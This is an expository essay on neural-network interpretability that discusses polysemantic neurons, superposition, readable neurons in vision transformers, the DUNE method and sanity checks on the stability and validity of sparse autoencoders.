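InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, has a neuron that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron, called 4e:55, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. If such neurons are common, and the things they respond to really are unrelated, then individual neurons can't be the network's interpretable units. ViTs also have hidden neurons, so the explanation of 4e:55 matters for them too.

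The usual explanation was superposition. Superposition concerns a whole layer instead of a single neuron, so it differs from polysemanticity, as the title *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests.

Suppose a layer has two neurons for three features: cat faces, car fronts and boats. The first neuron fires for cats and cars, and the second fires for cats and boats. The next layer can still distinguish the three, because both neurons firing means a cat, the first alone means a car, and the second alone means a boat. A car parked beside a boat also makes both neurons fire, so the next layer processes the pair as a cat. This error has little effect on the model's overall performance if cars and boats rarely appear together.

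On this explanation, the pairing of cats with cars is arbitrary, and the network could have paired cats with something else and worked about as well. Someone who studied only the first neuron would learn very little, because the information is in the combination of neurons.

*Zoom In* (Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, 2020) describes an apparent case of this in a circuit in InceptionV1. A car feature seems to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover.

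### The V-shape explanation

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread the evidence from InceptionV1. He now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation and that the model's neurons mostly group related things.

*AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, describes his new account of 4e:55, in which the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts both excite the neuron because they share this shape. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

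Another press account, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how researchers could have missed this. They often study a neuron through feature visualisation, which changes the pixels of a synthetic picture step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the process tended to add whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the synthetic pictures activate the network more like real photographs do. They also looked for the pictures that suppressed the neuron most.

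The dog neurons in the *Zoom In* circuit turned out to detect things that face the camera and have two matching sides. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason that a dog does, and they feed into both car and dog detectors. If the network had instead spread a separate car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata found no such neuron, and he doesn't know of this structure in any other published circuit.

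Any two things have something in common, so a common property is easy to find after the fact. The flames and the round shapes are better evidence than the cats and cars, because someone who thought the neuron responded to "cat or car" would have predicted neither. But a few examples can't show how much of the neuron's activity the V shape explains.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Many neurons respond to things that share no single shape or theme. Cammarata explains most of these neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from one thing to a related thing, and from there to another. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 gives a visual example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields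 and finally broccoli.

This differs from the arbitrary packing of superposition because each step has a reason, so knowing what a neuron already detects should help predict what it will detect next. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so an explanation built backwards from the final list of images is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, and Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has done so, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

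Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that responds to rapeseed and broccoli has no short description. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's claim applies the word "readable" too broadly, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, as reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

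### Better architectures and a layer of ten neurons

Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata says the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made the problem look worse. When he trained a network with ordinary modern improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, whose changes include residual connections.

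The last layer is a favourable place to look, because it comes just before a classifier whose categories people have already named. That can't be the whole explanation, since the last layer of InceptionV1 also comes just before such a classifier. But the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence about middle layers, where features have no ready-made names. Cammarata describes the whole network as broadly legible, which is a looser claim.

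He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in the small versions responded to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition theory, one would expect some neurons in the small versions to combine cars with unrelated things instead.

Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1, called 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Two others responded to round shapes in general.

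This test is weaker than it looks because superposition theory doesn't clearly predict arbitrary mixtures here. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features shared dimensions, and the networks dropped the less important of the common features. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so merging or dropping curve detectors is compatible with both explanations. Rare features such as cats and cars would be a better test, so the networks of different sizes are more informative than the layer of ten.

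InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt are both convolutional vision networks. Cammarata reports similar results in transformers such as Qwen3-32B, but these are language models. ConvNeXt's residual connections make it more like a ViT than InceptionV1 is, so ViT neurons might be readable too, but this needs to be tested on ViTs.

### Pictures of what ViT neurons detect

*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to look at ViT neurons directly. They used feature visualisation, starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it to raise one unit's total activation over all patches. To avoid meaningless fine patterns, they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and repeatedly shifted the image, changed its colours and added noise during the process. They then compared each synthetic image with the real photographs that activated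 the unit most.

Ghiasi and colleagues first tried visualising the keys, queries and values, the vectors that an attention head uses to compute relevance and carry information between tokens. The pictures were mostly high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The hidden neurons of the MLP blocks gave much clearer pictures. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect gravel. In the photograph that activated it most, of a lizard on a pebbly road, it responded to nearly all the stony patches but not to the lizard. They visualised neurons in 38 models and found the familiar progression from textures to parts to whole objects.

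They suggest that the difference comes from the number of dimensions available. In ViT-B/16, the keys, queries and values each have only a quarter as many coordinates as an MLP block has hidden neurons, so the network has to mix more features in the smaller space.

A simpler explanation doesn't involve superposition. Like the residual stream, the query, key and value vectors lack a privileged basis. A head uses only the dot product of a query and a key, which stays the same if both rotate together, and the weights that read the values can undo a rotation of the values. The hidden neurons do have a privileged basis, and we would expect the contrast that Ghiasi and colleagues found from this difference alone.

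In CLIP, some hidden neurons responded to ideas with no characteristic appearance. One fired for a wide range of scenes related to music, and another for images related to death. Someone who judged these neurons only by visual similarity might call them polysemantic, even though the images share an obvious theme. The monosemanticity score has this problem when it uses DINOv2 to compare images, because DINOv2 was trained without captions that could link images that look nothing alike.

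These pictures show that readable hidden neurons exist in ViTs, but not how common they are. Synthetic pictures can also mislead, as Cammarata argues about 4e:55, though pairing them with real photographs reduces the risk.

Activation maps are less useful in the last layer, where a neuron that responded to shopping carts was active fairly evenly across the picture. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on ViT-B/16's class token and applied it to individual patch tokens without retraining. It was right 75.75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84.20 per cent for the class token. In the last layer, nearly every patch token, not just the outliers, holds information about the whole image.

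### Superposition between the neurons

Hidden neurons can be readable even if other parts of the network use superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that a typical transformer working near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

One of her reasons is that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In ViT-Base, the MLP blocks together have 48 neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, and the attention heads write to the stream too. The neurons can't all write in directions at right angles to one another.

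Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.036 in size. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to noise of about 0.16. A hidden neuron that detects fur would then receive about 1 when there is fur and about 0 when there isn't, with errors usually well under 0.5. By firing only above 0.5, it can remove most of the noise. If the same neuron also represented wheels, its output would be ambiguous, and the next layer would have to handle that ambiguity as well as the noise in the residual stream.

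The same arithmetic suggests a problem for ViTs. With 500 other features active, roughly the number of latents that Joseph and colleagues needed for a CLIP patch, the noise rises to about 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through many false signals. The actual noise may be lower because CLIP's features overlap less than random directions do, because many of them are weak, or because the SAEs use several latents where the network uses one feature.

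Linsefors also thinks that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network. Her last reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If a block performs fewer functions than it has neurons, each function can have its own neuron.

Her proposal would explain why the two sides of the dispute find different things. Researchers who look at hidden neurons find many that are readable, while those who look at the residual stream find mixtures and need an SAE to separate them. But even in the residual stream, a coordinate may be mixed because features don't line up with the axes, rather than because of superposition.

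### Splitting a unit with DUNE

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a polysemantic unit by splitting the weights of its incoming connections, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions. DUNE requires no labels or second network.

If a unit has incoming weights $W_u$ and the previous layer has activations $q$, each previous unit's contribution is its weight times its activation:

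$$c = W_u \odot q .$$

The researchers collect the patches that activate the unit most and compute $c$ for each. They scale these vectors to the same length and group them with a clustering algorithm that sets the number of groups automatically. They then create one subunit per group. If an incoming connection matters much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the connection's full weight. If several groups stand out, their subunits split the weight equally, and if none does, all the subunits split it equally.

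For example, a unit that responds to dogs and violins might have three inputs, with weights 2, 1 and 1. The first input is active for dogs, the second for violins and the third for both.

| Picture | Inputs | Contributions | Original unit | Dog subunit, weights (2, 0, 0.5) | Violin subunit, weights (0, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

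The original unit outputs 3 for both pictures, but the subunits' outputs differ between them. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their outputs always add up to the original output, and splitting the unit doesn't change the network's behaviour.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on a Base DINOv2 model. The coherence score in the table measures the similarity among the inputs that most activate a unit. The description score measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across the whole dataset, including weak activations. The last two columns give the classification accuracy with the reconstructed activations and the share of activation variance that each method recovers.

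| Method | Coherence | Description score | Accuracy | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Top-k SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE had the best coherence and description scores of all the methods tested, but three vision-language models ranked it second of 12 for coherence, behind a matrix factorisation method that recovered only 57 per cent of the variance. The original units came ninth. Subunits from repeated runs on the same data were 92 per cent similar on average. The researchers also used DUNE to remove concepts, such as a cake, from a language model's descriptions of photographs. At several removal rates, this preserved more of the other content than editing the original units or SAE latents did.

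Dividing the weights at random would also give parts that add up exactly, so the perfect reconstruction is not evidence that the subunits are real. The coherence score somewhat favours DUNE, because it measures similarity in the model's own representation and DUNE groups patches by activations inside the same model. The description score and the vision-language models' ranking are therefore better evidence that the split follows differences in meaning.

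The layer in this experiment had 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, which matches the final projection of an MLP block. DUNE was therefore apparently splitting the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons. As with the coordinates of the class token, low scores here aren't evidence that hidden neurons are uninterpretable.

DUNE's high scores may even support Linsefors's proposal. Dogs and violins can activate an output through different hidden neurons only if those neurons distinguish dogs from violins. This suggests that at least some hidden neurons, or groups of them, are more specific than the outputs they feed, but the scores don't show whether each hidden neuron has one meaning on its own.

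### Telling a broad concept from an arbitrary mixture

The images that activate a neuron most strongly aren't enough to tell whether it detects one broad feature or several unrelated ones. When people rate a neuron as hard to interpret, it may respond to an arbitrary mixture of things, or they may have missed a feature the images share, such as a V shape. One way to distinguish these explanations is to create images for which they predict different responses.

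| Picture | If 4e:55 detects V shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face with pointed ears | Fires | Fires |
| Two jets of water in a V | Fires | Silent |
| Car with a rounded front | Weak or silent | Fires |
| Plain V on a blank background | Fires | Silent |

The jets of water support the V-shape explanation. The rounded car would be an especially useful test, because it is still a car but lacks the supposed common property. The same test would work for a ViT neuron, as long as someone writes down the proposed concept before seeing the new pictures. It is harder to apply when the proposed concept already covers many loosely related things, since its defenders can always add another to explain a failed prediction.

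Researchers can also trace which earlier units make the neuron fire. DUNE does this, as does the earlier *PURE*, by Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues. *PURE* took the 100 images that most activated each neuron near the end of ResNet, a convolutional network, and clustered them by which neurons in the previous layer were responsible. One neuron's images separated into lipstick and boars, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. Another's separated into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which are obviously related.

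Different routes into a neuron don't prove that it has different meanings, as the white spots show. A neuron for music would probably receive input from both guitar and piano detectors, and a clustering algorithm could split it into guitars and pianos. Each part would be more coherent by DUNE's scores, but that wouldn't show that "music" was an arbitrary mixture. Finding a shared route is more decisive, because if cat faces and car fronts excite 4e:55 through the same detectors for slanted lines, the neuron is responding to something they have in common.

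The other half of the test is how the neuron affects later layers. If later neurons respond in the same way whether the music neuron fired for a guitar or a piano, the network is treating both as one thing. If the neuron is a mixture, later neurons would need to combine its output with that of other neurons to distinguish the features, as in the example with cats, cars and boats. But later neurons may also do this with a broad concept, for example by combining "V shape" with "fur" to detect a cat and with "metal" to detect a car. The test should therefore check whether any later neuron uses the signal simply as a V shape, for example to build a larger shape.

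Researchers made similar arguments about language models in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in one model had a single dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 active neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 14,000 in the smallest. Even if people can interpret every neuron, they may not be able to follow an explanation that involves so many.

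Retraining a network can test whether it pairs features arbitrarily, without relying on anyone's idea of what counts as related. If the pairings are arbitrary, a new training run from a different random start should usually produce different ones. With 1,000 features paired at random, cat faces would share a neuron with car fronts in about one run in a thousand. If they shared one in half of all runs, there would almost certainly be a reason. The reason need not be a shared shape, since superposition makes features that rarely appear in the same picture more likely to share a neuron. Comparing the recurring pairs with other pairs that appear together just as rarely would control for this. For ViTs, the comparison should use the hidden MLP neurons, because the coordinates of the residual stream could change from run to run even if the features stayed the same.

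## Whether the recovered features belong to the model or to the tool

Suppose a layer's activations fill a round disc evenly, so that no direction is special. An SAE with three latents can still describe every point using at most two of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. The images that most activate each latent will probably look alike, because a ViT tends to give similar images similar activations. Someone who looked only at those images would report three readable features, although any other three evenly spaced directions would have worked as well.

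SAE training rewards sparse descriptions whether or not the model builds its activations from sparse parts, so the readable latents that support the second view could come from the SAE rather than the model. Researchers have checked for this by planting known features, fixing some of the SAE's weights at random values, retraining it from a different random start, and comparing its latents with outside labels.

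### Planting known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and compared each true direction with the closest latent's direction.

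When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number per input. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

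In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as one would expect in real data. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common ones. A design can therefore reconstruct the data well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

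This was a hard case, though. By the formula for sparse recovery, $K \log(N/K)$, 20 active features out of 3,200 need roughly 100 dimensions, ignoring the constant, and the SAEs had only 100. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran a similar test with more dimensions (768) and about 60 active features. With 3,072 features, both standard and top-k SAEs found nearly all the directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.37 for standard SAEs and 0.18 for top-k, even though the formula gives a requirement of only about 320 dimensions. Random directions would score roughly 0.15. The design that did best in one test did worse in the other, so choosing top-k doesn't guarantee better recovery.

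Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, recovered almost every feature in all 16 of their settings, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs missed. They trace part of the problem to the encoder, which must compute the whole code in one step. In the earlier example, a picture with fur at strength 1 and wheels at strength 0.6 gave dot products of 0.7 for fur and 0.1 for wheels. The code (1, 0.6, 0) rebuilds the stored vector exactly, and a method that searches for the best code will find it. ConSDL does this search for every activation before it updates the directions. Searching helps even with the directions the SAE already learned. For a standard SAE with 3,072 latents, searching raised the correlation between the estimated and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98.

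### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues measured how well an SAE scores when it is prevented from learning much. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and handicapped some of them in one of three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns normally.
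- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, so training can change only how strong an input has to be to activate a latent, and the direction that the latent adds.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
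|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copied some latents' values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent, then measured how often a second copy of the model correctly predicted from the description whether a text would activate the latent. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on this test and fully trained ones 0.90.

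The near ties come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a real feature at right angles to it. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length one and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can thus learn a good deal about a feature, and its encoder is under no constraint at all.

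Tightening the constraint gives a fairer test. When each latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Variance explained fell to 69 per cent, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. One reason may be that the editing test involves training a selection of which latents to copy from tens of thousands. A set of poor directions can together produce a clean edit even if none of them is a unit of the model.

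Across layers, models and designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the two match overall. But the gaps are small enough that a high score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The same criticism applies to vision, where a success rate for editing latents in a ViT is stronger evidence if a soft-frozen SAE can't reach it.

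### Trained and random latents in CLIP

Korznikov and colleagues also studied one vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/32. They compared the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs of the same shape whose weights were all random. From each SAE they picked latents that fire on fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs. For each latent, they displayed ImageNet pictures that activated it at its maximum and at three lower levels, because if a latent has one meaning, the pictures that activate it weakly should fit that meaning too.

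At layers 3 and 9, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained latents were ambiguous, and they were not always clearly different from the random ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also found the middle layers hardest to interpret, so the ambiguity may come from the model's features at those layers as much as from the SAEs.

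The comparison has no score and no blind raters, so we can't use it to estimate how many trained latents beat random ones. It does show why a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a latent's direction is a component of CLIP's representation. A random latent picks out the images that lie furthest along a random direction, and those images resemble one another because CLIP has already placed similar images close together.

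### Groups of categories in DINOv2

A better result for SAEs comes from DINOv2. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the class token at each of the model's 40 layers and tested whether latents matched natural groups of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classes belong to WordNet, a tree of concepts in which a killer whale is a kind of whale and a whale is a kind of mammal. For each latent, the researchers found the smallest category that contains every class the latent responds to, and computed

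$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes that activate the latent}}{\text{number of classes in that category}} .$$

A latent that fires for both of ImageNet's whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, scores 2/2 = 1. If it also fires for submarines, the smallest category that contains all three might include most of the 1,000 classes, and the score would drop to almost zero.

| Units tested | Number | Coverage above 0.99 |
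|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| DINOv2's original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 |

The SAEs had 80 times as many successes as random directions, so their training found groupings that an arbitrary direction almost never picks out. In layer 36 alone, 90 latents completely covered a group of several classes, including sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. DINOv2's training used no labels, and the SAE's loss does not use WordNet. None of the 61,440 original coordinates succeeded, but the same number of random directions would produce only 0.75 successes on average, so the coordinates may be no worse than random.

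The 479 latents are about one in a thousand, but this share doesn't measure how many latents are readable. A latent for stripes, wheels or the left side of the picture would fail the test however clear its meaning, and one wrong class can ruin an otherwise good latent's score. But a latent that responds to a single class scores 1 automatically. The result shows that some latents capture structure that DINOv2 learned, but not whether the other 99.9 per cent do.

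The latents may also depend on the pictures used to train the SAE, which here came from ImageNet. A classifier trained on the final layer's latents was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than one trained on DINOv2's own vectors (83.8 against 83.2 per cent). It was much less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of the same classes (66.3 against 75.2 per cent). But it was slightly more accurate than the DINOv2 classifier on sketches, so unfamiliar style can't fully explain the gap.

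### Training the SAE again

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. But in the disc example, one run might place its latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the next at 60, 180 and 300. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that about 70 per cent of features differed between runs on the same model and data, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

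Most such studies pair up the latents of two SAEs so that the paired directions are as similar as possible, and count the close pairs. But two latents can have the same direction and fire on different parts of an image. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the latents do in DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Removing the paired latent from the second SAE gave another change, $\delta'$. The ablation "carries" from one SAE to the other if

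$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25 ,$$

with both sums taken over a set of test images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large just passes, because $(0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.25$.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Ablations that carried |
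|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

Doubling the number of latents at DINOv2's layer 11 lowered the share from 70 to 41 per cent, so the answer depends on the SAE's size as well as the model. The least stable SAEs were also the least sparse, with 552 active latents per token. That is close to the roughly 500 that Joseph and colleagues needed for a CLIP patch, and sparse coding theory predicts problems at that density. Results from language models fit this explanation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56 per cent with 128 and almost none with 256.

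Li included several controls. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. That was nearly inevitable, because at the layer where Li removed the latents, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The lowest value this can take is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, when $r = c\rho$, so the error can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The best of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions will typically have a $c$ of about 0.15. Errors at this layer predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting, so a random decoder had almost no chance.

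In a more informative control, Li trained SAEs on artificial tokens drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real tokens. If an SAE's latents depended only on the overall shape of the data, these latents should have matched those of SAEs trained on real tokens fairly often. In the two settings that included this control, only one pair out of 5,120 matched. The latents that recur therefore reflect finer structure in the model's activations.

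Recurrence still doesn't prove that a latent is a unit of the model. All five SAEs had the same training objective and images, so they could share a mistake, such as merging two concepts that usually appear together.

### What the unstable latents contain

The latents that don't recur may still contain something real. In the disc example, the two runs share no latents, but both describe the same disc. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on a large scale. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually, but together they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs.

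A shared subspace doesn't much help someone who wants to label or edit a single latent. Li replaced each latent with the best weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. This raised the number of pairs that passed only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 at DINOv2's layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. Two SAEs can therefore capture the same subspace but divide it into different latents, which a simple combination of the other SAE's latents can't reproduce.

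The most important features can be less stable than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined five models whose activations are strongly concentrated along one direction, including GPT-2. The 50 most important features recurred in only 5 to 11 per cent of comparisons between runs, compared with 47 to 63 per cent for all features. The rate for the top 50 was low because each SAE divided a few enormous activations along that direction differently among its latents. Removing the direction from the SAE's input raised the rate to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

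DINOv2's outlier tokens, which have unusually large norms, could cause similar instability in ViTs. An SAE trained on DINOv2's tokens may use many latents for the outliers and divide them differently in each run. Comparing SAEs trained on models with and without registers would show how much of the instability comes from the outliers.

### Making the runs agree

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and others introduced in 2025 for large vision models, try to solve the problem with the constraint that the SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* also had, that each latent's direction is a weighted average of real activations:

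$$d_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i , \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_{ij} = 1 .$$

An archetypal SAE can't use directions that point away from all the data, so two runs have fewer ways to differ. Choi and colleagues report that this makes dictionaries more consistent. According to Li, however, Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to how training starts and to the metric used to measure stability.

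This matters because SAE directions may not move far from where they start. Korznikov and colleagues found that one of their language-model SAEs explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random initial values, and 86 per cent by the end. Two SAEs that start from similar directions and barely move will agree whether or not they have found anything in the model. For example, a rule that the first latent always points to 0 degrees could make an SAE for the disc perfectly stable, even though the disc has no parts.

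ConSDL improves agreement between runs without requiring directions to be averages of the data. On two vision and two language models, its directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent across runs than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations were 35.9 per cent more consistent. Choi and colleagues also found that, on artificial data, the methods whose runs agreed most came closest to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. But that data consisted of sparse parts, so the result shows that agreement can help identify the right parts if they exist, and agreement is weaker evidence that they exist.

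### Stable features in language models

Two papers from October 2026 reach different conclusions about stability, and neither tested a vision model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a model's features are fixed units and that SAEs of different sizes find more or fewer of them. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "dog on grass" instead of one for "dog" and one for "grass". This uses one fewer latent, but to describe a dog on a sofa, the SAE has to combine "dog on grass" with something like "no grass". If dogs appear in enough different places, separate latents are more efficient.

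Peng and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea. If a dictionary of $M$ features describes every activation exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and the inputs cover the possible combinations richly enough, then any smaller dictionary that is also exact must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once. They also proved that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common features rather than mixtures of features.

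Tests of these predictions used two text embedding models and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, while a comparison method based on principal components shared at most 15 per cent and usually none. Some broad features disappeared as SAEs grew but returned in still larger ones. This suggests that the splitting of broad features into narrow ones, which researchers often cite as evidence that SAE features are arbitrary, may be temporary.

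Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on three language models, using different amounts of data, and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on only 5 million tokens came close to this reference SAE on reconstruction and several other tests. But in one Gemma-2-2B setup, only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched the reference's, compared with 29 per cent for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. An SAE can therefore perform well on these tests long before its individual features stabilise.

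The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because one paper varies the size of the SAE and the other the amount of data. Both make it plausible that some features are stable and that poorly trained SAEs miss others. Li trained the DINOv2 SAEs on 4,000 images, or about a million tokens, repeated many times. If ViTs behave like Gemma, training on more images might raise Li's percentages considerably.

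### Scores that disagree

Researchers also have to choose how to measure whether an SAE has found real features, and the common measures give conflicting answers. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models, which checks whether a language model's explanation of a latent can predict when the latent fires. They divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe each square. They then gave the language model Gemma the captions and activations for every square of five pictures that strongly activated a latent, and Gemma proposed a concept. Gemma used only that concept and the captions for ten new pictures, five of them random, to predict the activation in every square. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

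Shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the method uses the content of the pictures. Sixteen people did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62, but with so few pictures the true correlation could be from 0.13 to 0.87.

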